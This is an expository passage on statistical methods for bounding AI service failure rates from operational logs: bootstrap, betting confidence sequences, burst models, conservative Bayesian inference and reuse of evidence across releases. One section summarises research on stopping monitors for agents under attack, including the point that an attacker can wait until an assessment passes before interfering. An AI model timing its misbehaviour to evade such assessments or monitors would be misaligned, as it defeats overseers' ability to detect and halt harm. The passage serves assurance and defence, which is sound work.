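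*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing whether AI models understand charts of asset prices, has a similar problem. Its test items are grouped into episodes, each covering one asset on one date, and items from the same episode are dependent. The framework uses a block bootstrap for its fixed-size results and does not rely on shuffling to make the items independent. Shuffling a log's sessions would not help either, because it hides the dependence without adding information.

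Account resampling treats accounts as independent, so it misses the extra variation from an outage that affects thousands of them at once. If the sample log had both kinds of clustering, from separate causes, the extra variance from each would add up. The total variance would be 1 + 8 + 5, or 14 times the independent value, and the interval would be 336 to 664. The failure rate would then be between 1 in 29,800 and 1 in 15,100.

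All these intervals cover only confirmed failures. If the monitor catches 60% of moderate failures, dividing by 0.6 changes the interval from 369 to 631 confirmed failures to 615 to 1,052 actual moderate failures. The adjusted interval does not account for uncertainty about the 60%.

### Where resampling fails

Resampling can only reuse what the log contains. The sample log has no critical failures, so every artificial log has none, and the interval for their rate runs from zero to zero. That would mean critical failures are impossible, so a log with no failures needs a different method.

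A log with a few large bursts is more misleading because the interval looks reasonable. Suppose again that one afternoon's faulty update caused 400 of the 500 moderate failures, and that such updates happen once in 150 days on average. If the assessor resamples days, the bad day is absent from about 37% of the artificial logs and appears three or more times in about 8%. The resulting interval is roughly 85 to 1,310 failures. But the exact 95% interval for a single observed event extends to a long-run average of 5.6 events per 150 days, which would mean about 2,330 failures.

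Resampling does worse when the log contains no faulty update, as in 37% of 150-day periods. Such a log has about 100 failures, so resampling gives an interval of around 80 to 120 when the true average is 500. The interval would therefore miss the true rate at least 37% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

Resampling also can't produce a release or an outage that never occurred. The sample log covers five releases of 30 days each, and resampling can only change how much weight each one gets. Block methods also assume that the log is stationary, which is false if the releases had different failure rates. Resampling within each release avoids that assumption, but leaves only about four separate weeks to resample from in each.

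### What happens when operators check every day

The intervals described so far are valid if the operator fixes the log's length in advance and looks at the result once. Operators usually check a dashboard repeatedly instead, and may announce a result on the day it looks best. Each check is another chance for an ordinary interval to be wrong.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe measured in 1969 how repeated testing raises the error rate. *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (Statistics in Seattle blog, 2014) reproduced their table by simulating tosses of a fair coin and testing for bias after every toss, with a 5% error rate for each test. The chance of wrongly declaring bias at least once was about 17% within 50 tosses, 23% within 100 and 26% within 150. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that testing ten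 times without adjustment raises a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% for each test would bring it back to 5%.

McPherson's adjustment works if the operator decides the number and timing of the looks beforehand. For 150 daily looks, an assessor could divide the 5% equally among them, which would make each interval about 1.8 times as wide. But this ignores the fact that each day's log consists mostly of the previous day's. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, found that such corrections gave looser bounds than methods designed for continuous checking.

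One such method is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each moment in the log, with a 95% chance that all of them are correct. An operator can therefore check the results as often as desired and stop for any reason, including that the results look good. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones, but Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, kept them at most twice as wide across a 100,000-fold range of sample sizes.

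### Measuring evidence by betting

Many confidence sequences come from an imaginary betting game. Suppose an operator claims that at most 1% of sessions fail, and a sceptic bets against the claim, starting with $1. Before each session, the sceptic chooses a stake λ. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a game in which each session multiplies the sceptic's money by

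1 + λ(*z* − 0.01)

where *z* is 1 if the session fails and 0 if it does not. With λ = 10, a clean session multiplies the money by 0.9 and a failure multiplies it by 10.9. If the failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 10.9, which is 1. The game is then fair, and at any lower rate it favours the operator.

Suppose the fifth and eleventh sessions fail. After four clean sessions the sceptic has $0.66, and the first failure raises this to $7.15. Five more clean sessions reduce it to $4.22, and the second failure raises it to about $46. By Ville's inequality, if the claim were true, the chance of ever reaching $20 from a $1 start would be at most 1 in 20. The sceptic can therefore reject the claim at 95% confidence, and could have checked after every session without weakening the result. Statisticians call the running total an e-process.

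A low total is not evidence that the claim is true, since the sceptic may have bet badly or too few sessions may have run. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) constructs an interval by using a separate game against each possible failure rate. The interval contains every rate against which the bettor's money has not yet reached 20 times the starting amount. The method assumes that the probability of failure, given everything that has happened so far, is the same at every step. Bursts violate this assumption because one failure makes the next more likely.

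### Bounding the risk already run

Some confidence sequences need no assumption about dependence. The method of Howard and colleagues requires "neither independence nor a common mean", and a simple bound of this kind takes a few lines to derive.

Let *p*ₜ be the probability that session *t* fails, given everything in the log before it. Consider a balance that starts at $1. Each session multiplies it by e^(0.1*p*ₜ), and each failure also multiplies it by 0.9. Given the earlier log, the average multiplier for session *t* is e^(0.1*p*ₜ) × (1 − 0.1*p*ₜ), which is never more than 1. The balance therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however the sessions depend on one another.

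After *K* failures, the money equals 0.9ᴷ × e^(0.1*A*), where *A* is the sum of all the probabilities *p*ₜ. Nobody knows those probabilities, but the inequality holds anyway. Keeping the total below $20 and taking logarithms gives

*A* < 30 + 1.054*K*

at every moment, with 95% confidence. For the sample log's 500 moderate failures, *A* is below 557. Dividing by 10 million sessions gives an average risk below 1 in 18,000.

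The betting bound is tighter than the one from the block bootstrap. With nine times the independent variance, the bootstrap's one-sided 95% bound on the long-run count is about 610. The betting bound can be lower despite its weaker assumptions because the two methods bound different quantities. The block bootstrap estimates the long-run failure rate of a stationary process, while the betting bound covers only the average risk in the operator's sessions during the log.

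Once a faulty update has caused a few failures, the next session is likely to fail given the log so far, so *p*ₜ is high for the rest of the burst. A burst of 400 failures therefore adds about 400 to both the total risk and the failure count, and the bound remains valid.

For a log with no such burst and only 100 failures, the upper bound on total risk is 135, which is also correct. But if faulty updates happen once every 150 days on average and cause 400 failures each, the operator should expect 500 failures in the next 150 days. The two figures are consistent because the bound applies only to the period the log covers.

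An average over past releases can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first four releases in the sample log had 320 failures together and the fifth had 180. The average over all five is still 1 failure in 20,000 sessions, but the fifth release failed once in about 11,100. A bound on the current system's failure rate therefore has to start from the fifth release's data.

Inputs can change without making a model worse, so Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a monitor that raises an alarm only when errors exceed an earlier level by more than a chosen tolerance. They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it images that were blurred, shifted or covered by a zigzag. Only the shifted digits consistently triggered the alarm, although that distortion arguably looks the least harmful to a person. For gradual drift, they assume that observations are independent but not identically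 distributed, and track the average risk so far. The monitor also needs the correct answers for at least some cases, even if they arrive late, and AI operators often lack them.

Timans and colleagues make fewer assumptions about how the data change. They test whether the risk at every step, given the past, stays below a limit, and their false alarm guarantee holds under any kind of shift. They acknowledge that unpredictable change makes it much harder to give assurances about future risk.

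A monitor's guarantees may also not carry over when the model changes. According to *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which studies systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, earlier monitors of this kind guarantee their false alarm rate only for one fixed model. The paper proposes a single test that continues across successive configurations. Each configuration has its own error allowance, and the operator must fix the configuration, the allowance and the bet before the next question arrives. The test can then accumulate evidence that at least one configuration exceeded its allowance, but it does not predict how the next one will perform. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that after a sudden change in behaviour, operators may have to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them from new data.

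### A monitor with the power to stop the system

If a clean record cannot guarantee future reliability, an operator can keep monitoring the system and stop it when failures accumulate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) analyses this approach for systems under attack. Singh first proves that no finite assessment can rule out an attacker who waits until the system passes before interfering. A stricter statistical test does not help, because the attacker acts only after the test.

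Singh's monitor uses the same betting idea. The operator chooses a reference rate of harmful events, and the monitor runs many bets at once, each suited to a different rate above the reference. The system stops permanently when the combined winnings pass a limit. If the true rate, given the past, never exceeds the reference, the chance of a false alarm is at most the level the operator chose.

The second guarantee holds against any attacker, even one who can see the monitor's running total. The number of harmful events above the reference can grow only roughly as the square root of the deployment's length, whereas without monitoring an attacker can make it grow in proportion to the length. Spreading the bets reduced this excess in two simulated robot tasks lasting 100 episodes. The worst-case average excess was about 14 events in both tasks with many bets, compared with 35 and 24 with a single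 bet.

Singh then tested the monitor on an AI agent performing simulated banking tasks under attack. Over 48 attacked deployments of 24 tasks each, the monitor reduced the average number of security violations per deployment from 12.00 to 3.81. It stopped 45 of these deployments and raised no alarm in 48 others without an attack.

Roughly 70% of the reduction in violations came from stopping early. With the monitor, the average number of tasks fell from 24.00 to 12.21. Without it, there was one violation for every two tasks, and at that rate 12.21 tasks would have produced about six violations. An operator would have to weigh the violations avoided against the legitimate tasks left undone.

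The violations in this experiment were far more common than the failures in most service logs. If Singh's rule were applied to the sample log, with a reference rate of 1 moderate failure in 20,000 sessions and a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would allow up to about 145 excess failures over 10 million sessions before stopping the service. That might be tolerable for failures that staff can fix. Critical failures would already have caused harm before there was enough evidence to trigger the alarm. Singh's guarantees also require trustworthy records of outcomes, because an attack or fault that the operator's monitor misses would not count towards the alarm.

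## What a record with no failures shows when independence is in doubt

Resampling only works if the log contains failures, and the sample log has no critical ones. If failures may come in bursts, an assessor needs a model of those bursts to judge how much evidence a clean record provides.

### A model of failures in bursts

Klotz (1973) published a model with two parameters. The failure rate, *x*, is the probability that any given session fails, and λ is the probability that a session fails when the one before it failed. Sessions are independent if λ equals *x*, and failures come in bursts if λ is larger. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applies the model to software that has passed every test.

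For the failure rate to stay at *x*, a failure must follow a clean session with probability (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*). In a clean log, the first session is clean with probability 1 − *x*, and each of the other *n* − 1 sessions follows a clean one. Therefore, for small *x*,

P(no failures) = (1 − *x*) × [1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*)]ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ e^(−*n*(1−λ)*x*)

The 95% upper bound is the value of *x* that makes this probability 5%. At that point *n*(1 − λ)*x* is about 3, so

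*x* = (3/*n*) × 1/(1 − λ)

Each failure has probability 1 − λ of being the last in its burst, so a burst contains 1/(1 − λ) failures on average. A log with no failures puts an upper bound on how often bursts begin, so the upper bound on the failure rate is the rule-of-three bound multiplied by the mean burst length.

If critical failures came in bursts averaging 20, λ would be 0.95 and the sample log's bound would rise from 3 in 10 million to 60 in 10 million, or about 1 in 167,000.

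| λ | Mean burst length | 95% bound, per 10 million | Bound from effective sample size, per 10 million |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 57 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 60 | 117 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 300 | 597 |

In the ideal case, the log easily supported the claim that fewer than 1 session in a million fails critically. When failures come in bursts, the log supports that claim at 95% confidence only if the bursts average no more than about three failures.

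Burst length does not affect the chance of another period without critical failures. With a flat prior for how often bursts begin, the chance of a second 150 days without one is still 50%, given the sample log. But if a failure does occur, the operator should expect 20 failures instead of one.

### Why effective sample size is the wrong correction

The last column of the table comes from dividing the number of sessions by the design effect, as an assessor would when estimating a rate from many failures. In this model the correlation between neighbouring sessions is almost exactly λ and decays geometrically, so the effective sample size is *n*(1 − λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.95, the 10 million sessions count as about 256,000, and the rule of three gives a bound 39 times the original instead of 20 times.

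The extra factor comes from variation in burst length. Someone estimating a failure rate has to allow for that variation, because a log with one burst of 60 failures gives a very different count from a log with one burst of 2. In a clean log no burst has begun, so only the average burst length matters. If every burst had exactly 20 failures, both corrections would be 20.

The gap can be much wider than a factor of two. Suppose critical failures clustered as the moderate ones did in the faulty-update example, with 100 isolated failures and one burst of 400. The mean burst length would be about 5 and the design effect about 320.

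An assessor who estimates λ from neighbouring sessions can also underestimate how many failures one fault causes. In the model, a burst ends at the first clean session, but real faults often affect only some of the traffic. During the worst hour of Claude's routing error in 2025, 16% of requests to one model went to the wrong servers. If each request to that model failed independently at that rate, λ would be about 0.16 and the mean run of failures only 1.2, although a single bug caused thousands of failures. In such cases, the assessor should multiply the rule-of-three bound by the average number of failures per cause, whether or not those failures are consecutive.

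Bursts also change the correction for missed failures. Suppose bursts average 20 failures and the monitor catches 60% of critical failures, each independently of the others. It would miss every failure in only about 3% of bursts, and the bound would rise from 60 to 62 in 10 million. If the monitor instead catches either all of a burst or none of it, the bound rises to 100 in 10 million. The higher bound is safer, because failures with the same cause tend to look alike.

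### When a longer log adds nothing

The bound rises as λ approaches 1. At λ = 1, every session has the same outcome as the first, so the probability of a clean log is 1 − *x* regardless of the log's length. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 95%, whether the log contains one clean session or 10 million.

Few real services behave exactly like this, but several ordinary problems have the same effect. Salako and Zhao mention tests that are all too easy and a checking procedure that fails to recognise failures. A monitor that catches no critical failures has the second problem.

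An assessor cannot tell from the log which value of λ is right. The probability of a clean log depends almost entirely on the product (1 − λ)*x*, so a rate of 3 in 10 million with isolated failures and a rate of 60 in 10 million with bursts of 20 fit the record equally well. The assessor would normally estimate λ from bursts of failures in the log, but a clean log has none. They must therefore find other evidence about λ or work out what they can claim without knowing it.

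### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference in 2011 as a way to make claims from incomplete beliefs. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a prior that gives a probability to every possible range of failure rates. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that an assessor who writes down a complete prior usually adds assumptions that no evidence supports.

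For independent sessions, the method has five steps:

1. Choose an engineering goal, ε, which is a failure rate the developers tried to achieve.
2. State the confidence θ that the system meets this goal, using evidence from before the log began, such as tests and design reviews.
3. Choose the claim to assess, that the failure rate is no higher than some bound *b*, where *b* is above ε.
4. Consider every prior that gives probability θ to rates up to ε, and update each one with the log.
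5. Report the lowest confidence in the claim that any of them produces.

Nobody has to try all the priors, because Zhao and colleagues prove which one is worst. For a clean log, it puts all of θ on the rate ε itself, where a clean log is least likely among the rates that meet the goal. It puts the remaining belief just above *b*, where a clean log is most likely among the rates that break the claim. The lowest confidence is then

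θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

Suppose the sample log's assessor is 50% confident that the critical-failure rate is at most 1 in 10 million and wants to claim that it is below 1 in a million. A system with a rate of exactly 1 in 10 million would produce 10 million clean sessions with probability e⁻¹, or 37%. A system with a rate just above 1 in a million would do so with probability e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. After 10 million clean sessions, the assessor's confidence in the claim is therefore at least about 99.99%.

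Conservative Bayesian inference can require more or less evidence than the standard frequentist calculation, depending on the assessor's prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far driverless cars must travel without a fatality to support, at 95% confidence, a fatality rate no higher than that of human drivers. The frequentist answer is 275 million miles. Under the Bayesian method, an assessor who began with 90% confidence that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles, while one who began with 10% confidence would need 476 million.

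The method cannot support any claim stricter than the engineering goal, however long the clean record, because the assessor never stated a belief about lower failure rates. The worst prior also depends on the claim. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing the worst prior for one kind of claim to assess another, such as the average failure rate, will give results that are too optimistic.

### Adding doubt about independence

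Salako and Zhao extended the method to assessors who think sessions are probably but not certainly independent. Their assessor has a complete prior for the failure rate, and gives some probability to failures coming in bursts and some to failures and successes alternating more than chance would produce. The assessor does not say how strong either kind of dependence would be, or which failure rates it would accompany.

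The theorem identifies the least favourable way to fill these gaps. This assigns the doubt about bursts to systems that break the bound, with λ = 1, because they would then be very likely to produce a clean record despite breaking it. It assigns the doubt about alternation to systems that meet the bound, with λ = 0, which makes their clean record as unlikely as possible.

Salako and Zhao applied this to a nuclear reactor's protection system with a required failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. They gave each kind of dependence a probability of 5% and tried three priors, which began with 60%, 63% and 83% confidence that the system met this requirement. In all three cases, confidence at first rose almost as fast as under independence, then more slowly. It then peaked and fell towards zero, even though every test succeeded.

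With the 63% prior, their formula gives about 83% confidence after 20,000 clean tests, compared with 95% under independence. Confidence falls to about 65% after 100,000 clean tests and about 17% after a million.

The decline occurs because even a good system sometimes fails. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands would very probably fail at least once in a million independent tests. But if the tests were perfectly dependent, so that they all passed or all failed together, a system with a failure probability just above 10⁻⁴ would pass all million with probability 0.9999. So as the clean record grows, dependence becomes a more likely explanation for it than it was before, relative to ordinary good reliability.

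Salako and Zhao prove that confidence eventually falls to zero if the assessor gives any nonzero probability to bursts. Doubt about alternation has no visible effect, because a long run without failures is evidence against alternation.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, dropped the requirement for a complete prior. The assessor needs only a goal ε, the confidence θ in meeting it, and the probabilities of the two kinds of dependence. If φ is the probability of bursts, and is no greater than 1 − θ, the lowest confidence after *n* clean sessions is approximately

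θe^(−*n*ε) / [θe^(−*n*ε) + (1 − θ − φ)e^(−*nb*) + φ(1 − *b*)]

The last term does not shrink as *n* grows. The table gives the formula's results for clean logs like the sample log, with the same goal and claim as before and a 5% probability of bursts.

| Clean sessions | Lowest confidence if sessions are independent | Lowest confidence with 5% doubt |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 million | 71% | 68% |
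| 4.4 million | 98% | 85% |
| 10 million | 99.99% | 79% |
| 30 million | over 99.99% | 33% |

The sample log is already past the peak. A much smaller doubt can also matter when the assessor wants high confidence. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 clean tests supported a 99% bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ if the tests were independent. A 0.35% probability of bursts raised that bound to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

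Salako and Muhammad found the same pattern in a more general model than Klotz's, with separate probabilities for false positives and false negatives after each kind of outcome. Unless the assessor was certain of independence, confidence rose at first as the record without failures grew, then fell to zero.

### When a few failures support more confidence than none

The worst case for a clean record is perfect dependence, where every outcome is the same as the first, and a record with both failures and successes rules it out. In Salako and Zhao's driverless car example, an assessor wants to claim fewer than 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile, with an engineering goal of 10⁻¹⁰ and a lowest achievable rate of 10⁻¹⁵. If the cars have no fatal events, doubt about independence eventually lowers confidence in the claim, whereas a few isolated fatal events followed by enough clean miles bring confidence close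 to certainty.

In the short term, each failure still greatly increases the number of clean miles needed to support the claim, and consecutive failures increase it further. The advantage appears only over very long distances, and only if the assessor started with more confidence in the goal than in bursts. Otherwise, after isolated failures, the lowest confidence stays at zero however many clean miles follow.

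An operator therefore has no reason to welcome a critical failure. The failure in this example proves that failures can happen and be noticed without continuing indefinitely. An operator can look for the same proof in less harmful ways, such as by planting failures to check that the monitor flags them.

### Software that may be free of faults

Confidence does not fall to zero if the system might have no faults at all. A fault-free system produces a clean record of any length with certainty, so a longer record never counts against it. Setting ε to zero in the formula, Salako and Zhao show that the lowest confidence rises and levels off at

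θ / [θ + (1 − *b*)φ]

where θ is now the confidence that the software is free of faults. If θ is 0.7 and φ is 0.05, the limit is about 0.93. Further clean sessions cannot distinguish a fault-free system from a perfectly dependent one. To reach 95%, the assessor would have to reduce the doubt about bursts to below 3.7%.

Salako and Zhao consider this plausible for a nuclear protection system simple enough to be free of faults. They rule it out for driving software, which relies on imperfect machine learning to perform a complex task. Evidence from computer vision supports them. Salako and Muhammad cite an evaluation of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets, in which all the detectors made persistent errors. They expect some error to remain whenever a system learns from limited data.

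The argument is no stronger for a language model. Its outputs vary by chance, so even a model that almost always behaves well may have a small probability of producing a harmful answer.

A small piece of conventional software around the model is a better candidate. Zhao and colleagues give the example of subsystems that bring a car to a safe stop, which engineers can build without machine learning and so verify by ordinary methods. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a fixed limit on payments or a rule that blocks the deletion of customer records. If engineers have good evidence that such a rule is correct and that the agent cannot bypass it, they can claim some probability that the critical failure it guards against is impossible. The claim would not cover harmful advice or any other failure outside the rule.

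In a presentation on driverless cars, Strigini (2021) cautioned that even simple safety monitors are only possibly perfect, and that perfection becomes less likely as the environment grows more complex. A content filter that has to interpret ordinary language is therefore much less likely to be perfect than a payment limit.

The exception also covers failure rates slightly above zero. If ε were 1 in a billion instead, the lowest confidence after 10 million clean sessions would still be 93% in the same example, because such a system would almost certainly have a clean log of that length. An AI developer could in principle make this argument for a whole model, but would first need strong evidence from outside the log that the failure rate is this low, which no feasible number of tests could demonstrate.

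### Whether the worst case is too extreme

Few assessors would believe that sessions are either independent or perfectly dependent, with nothing in between. It also seems odd that more success should reduce confidence, and the caution can require much more evidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives the example of an assessor who wants about 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will succeed. Under a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 clean demands. If the assessor states only the probability that this prior assigns to each of three ranges of failure rate, the number rises to 46,861.

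Salako and Muhammad reply that the worst prior fills in whatever the assessor left unstated, rather than describing what the assessor believes. An assessor who objects to the result can therefore state more beliefs, provided there is evidence for them. As the stated beliefs become more detailed, the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation.

Salako and Zhao recommend using the method to check how much the assumption of independence matters. The assessor calculates confidence in the claim twice, first assuming independence and then allowing for doubt about it. The larger the gap between the two results, the more the claim depends on the assumption.

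Some of the decline in the sample log's table comes from placing all the favourable belief exactly at the goal of 1 in 10 million, which is an extreme choice. If the assessor spread that belief evenly between zero and the goal, confidence would be 86% instead of 79% after 10 million clean sessions, and 67% instead of 6% after 50 million. The steep fall in the table is therefore not a forecast of how a reasonable person's confidence would change.

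The cap on confidence is much harder to dismiss. If an assessor gives 5% probability to the claim being false and the log being clean anyway, no number of clean sessions can reduce that 5%. Clean sessions can then never raise confidence in the claim above 95%, whatever the rest of the prior looks like. Investigating the doubt itself is more useful than collecting more of the same sessions.

Popov (2026) criticised such methods in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*. According to Salako and Muhammad, Popov compared a model that separated a car's modes of operation with a conservative calculation that ignored them, and the conservative calculation was not always the more cautious of the two. Salako and Muhammad reply that it would have been more cautious if it had included the modes. The guarantee that the calculation is conservative does not cover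 details left out of the model, such as the modes here or the type of failure when logs omit it.

### Evidence that limits the length of bursts

If evidence supports an upper limit on λ below 1, the assessor can use that limit instead of assuming λ = 1. The term φ(1 − *b*) then becomes approximately φe^(−*n*(1−λ)*b*), which shrinks as the log grows. If bursts average at most 20 failures, the lowest confidence in the sample log's 1-in-a-million claim rises from 79% to 86%, and if they average at most six, it rises to 95%. In this example, confidence keeps growing with further clean sessions only if the mean burst length is below ten, which is the ratio of the claimed bound to the engineering goal.

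Knowledge of what causes bursts of failures is one source of evidence about independence. Salako and Zhao list several known causes, including inputs that stay for a while in the range that triggers a fault and a first failure that corrupts the software's internal state. They consider independence more reasonable for systems that receive rare demands and reset between them. An AI service that starts each session afresh is closer to this than an agent with lasting memory, but in both cases a faulty server or update can still affect many sessions.

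An operator can also limit the size of a burst by stopping the service. The sample log averages about 2,800 sessions an hour, so if the operator always halts the service within ten minutes of the first critical failure, a burst cannot contain more than about 460 failures. That limit alone gives a weak bound of around 1 in 7,000 sessions. If engineers can also show that a typical fault would affect only 1% of sessions, a burst would average about six failures. Both figures depend on someone noticing the first failure, so the operator should test the alarm and the shutdown procedure together.

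An assessor who is collecting new evidence can get a tighter bound by spreading out the sample. Suppose reviewers have time to read 100,000 sessions, and failures come in bursts averaging 20 consecutive sessions. If they read one continuous stretch and find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 6 in 10,000. If they read every hundredth session instead and find no failures, the bound is 3 in 100,000, because those sessions are almost independent. Choosing sessions at random from the whole period works about as well.

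Thinning a log that reviewers have already checked in full does not help. Keeping only every hundredth session of the sample log would raise the upper bound from 60 to 300 in 10 million, because thinning discards clean sessions that still provide some evidence. Spacing sessions out also cannot remove a cause that lasts throughout the log, such as a flaw in the monitor.

An assessor can estimate how long bursts tend to be from less serious failures of the same type. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.01 within accounts, the 500 moderate failures fell in about 83 accounts, with six in each. If critical failures clustered in the same way, the upper bound on their rate would be 18 in 10 million. With the faulty update, the mean was about five failures per cause, but one burst contained 80% of the failures. A second burst of that size would have raised the mean to almost nine, so an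 assessor should allow for much longer bursts than the mean suggests.

The comparison is most convincing when the lesser failures arise in the same way as the critical ones. If an agent repeatedly tries to delete records and a permission check blocks each attempt, the blocked attempts show how successful deletions might cluster if the check failed. A burst of slow or garbled answers from a faulty server shows little about how deletions would cluster. Klotz's model treats all failures alike, so the assessor has to use knowledge of the system to justify the comparison. For the sample log, the 95% confidence in the 1-in-a-million claim is only as strong as the evidence that critical failures would come in groups of six or fewer.

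## Carrying the record over to a changed system

The sample log's 10 million sessions came from five releases, but a buyer will use only the fifth or a later one. An assessor therefore has to decide how much evidence the older sessions provide about the current system.

### Deciding when a release ends

A release ends whenever the model, instructions, tools or safeguards change. The size of a change is a poor guide to its effects. For example, a change meant to discard old reasoning only once introduced the bug that made Claude Code forgetful. An operator that rents its model from another company may not know about a change, which is one reason to log the names of both the model requested and the model that answered.

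A release's record can still be useful after the release ends, but the assessor has to ask whether the change could affect the failure in question, such as an agent deleting customer records. A new search tool could, because the agent may mistake text on a web page for instructions. A new model could affect deletions in ways that no engineer can trace. New users and new tasks can also change the failure rate, even within the same release, because they change the operational profile.

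| What changes | How the failure rate can change | When older sessions may still count |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any behaviour may shift, including behaviour nobody meant to alter | If separate evidence shows that the new model is no worse |
| Instructions | One new sentence can affect replies to unrelated requests | If the new wording reaches only sessions that the assessor can leave out |
| Tools | The system can do new kinds of harm | For tasks in which the system cannot call the new tool |
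| Safeguards | Removing a filter exposes failures it used to stop | If the change only adds a block that cannot itself cause harm |
| Users | New people make different requests | After reweighting, if earlier users made similar requests |
| Tasks | Harder tasks become more common | After reweighting, if the log contains enough of those tasks |

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for arguing that systems with machine learning are safe. Their template for updates separates the claim that a change is adequate from the claim that engineers implemented and deployed it correctly. This distinction matters for AI services because Claude's three bugs in 2025 were all in the infrastructure.

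A new monitor can make two releases look different even if they fail equally often. A monitor that caught 90% of the sample log's estimated 833 moderate failures would have found 750 instead of 500. An assessor who compared the two counts would wrongly conclude that the system had become 50% worse.

### Pooling, resetting and partial weighting

If the assessor pools all five releases and the ideal conditions hold, the 95% upper bound on the rate of critical failures is 3 in 10 million. This is a bound on the average rate across the releases, because the probability of a clean log depends only on the total number of failures expected across them. If the first four releases carried no risk, the fifth release's rate could be five times that bound, or 15 in 10 million.

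Counting only the fifth release's 2 million sessions gives the same figure, 15 in 10 million. Pooling therefore supports a stronger claim about the current system only if someone can show that the system is no worse than earlier releases.

Resetting the count with each release is safer but requires many more sessions. At a failure rate of 1 in a million, there is a 13.5% chance that 2 million sessions would all go well, so the fifth release alone supports the 1-in-a-million claim with only 86% confidence. Reaching 95% would take another million clean sessions, or 15 days at the current level of use. An operator that ships a new release every 30 days would never reach 95%. After the first clean day of each release, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 22,000.

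Partial weighting is a compromise in which each older session counts as a fraction of a new one.

| Treatment of the first four releases | Sessions counted | 95% bound, per 10 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full weight | 10 million | 3 |
| Half weight | 6 million | 5 |
| One-eighth weight | 3 million | 10 |
| No weight | 2 million | 15 |

The 1-in-a-million claim requires giving old sessions a weight of at least one eighth, and assessors cannot tell from the log whether that weight is fair. Giving clean old sessions any weight above zero lowers the bound, even if the newest release is much worse than the others. Some assessors might prefer to halve the weight with each earlier release. The five releases would then count as 3.9 million sessions, and adding more earlier releases of the same size would never bring the total to 4 million.

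Comparing moderate failures across releases is a partial check on whether to pool them. Suppose again that the first four releases averaged 80 moderate failures each and the fifth had 180. If failures were independent, the gap of 100 would be about seven standard errors. If clustering in time multiplied the variance by nine, the gap would be about 2.4 standard errors, which is still a good reason to treat the fifth release separately. Similar counts would be weaker evidence for pooling, because a change can make critical failures more likely without affecting moderate ones.

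The operator should choose the rule for which releases to count before seeing the results. Suppose the first of five releases had one critical failure and the others had none. Pooling all five gives a bound of 4.7 in 10 million. If the operator drops the first release because engineers have since fixed the fault, the bound falls to 3.75 in 10 million and the remaining record has no critical failures. Dropping it is defensible only if the operator also drops releases that had no failures whenever engineers make a similar change.

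### Proven in use

In a "proven in use" argument, a company justifies using existing software by its past operation, even if nobody developed it to the relevant safety standard. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a typical attempt. A client wants to run critical software on an existing operating system and needs to meet level 3 of IEC 61508. Its detailed logs cover about 100 million hours in which the function in question never failed. Level 3 requires 46 million failure-free hours at 99% confidence, so the record looks more than long enough.

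The difficulty is deciding what counts as one run. An operating system carries information forward from startup to shutdown, so Ladkin and Littlewood treat that whole period as a single run, whose input is the entire timed sequence of signals. Few such sequences would ever occur twice. The arithmetic is valid only if inputs in the new application have the same distribution as those in the logs, and Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how anyone could demonstrate this in practice.

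Ladkin and Littlewood also write that the exact logged inputs must occur again, which is stricter than the arithmetic requires. The rule of three works even if no input repeats, provided that past and future inputs come from the same distribution. Similarly, a pollster with a random sample can learn about an election without interviewing the same people who later vote. Their practical objection still holds, because a client cannot compare the frequencies of sequences that each occurred once.

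Restarting a system may not erase its past. Ladkin and Littlewood repeat a story about the Linux kernel, which leaves part of its working memory untouched at start-up and uses the contents to seed its random-number generator. When someone added code to set that memory to zero, the generator stopped working effectively. The correct version needs the leftover contents, so it doesn't start each run from a defined state.

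Uses of software that keeps some memory can still count as separate trials. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a controller that stores recent temperatures, calculates how fast they are rising and triggers a protective function. The protective function has no memory of its own, so each use of it can be one trial.

An AI service that starts every session afresh nearly meets these conditions. Its answers vary by chance, but an assessor can treat the random numbers behind them as part of the input. If an agent reads its memory from a file at the start of each session, the file is also part of the input, and the assessor has to ask whether future files will resemble past ones.

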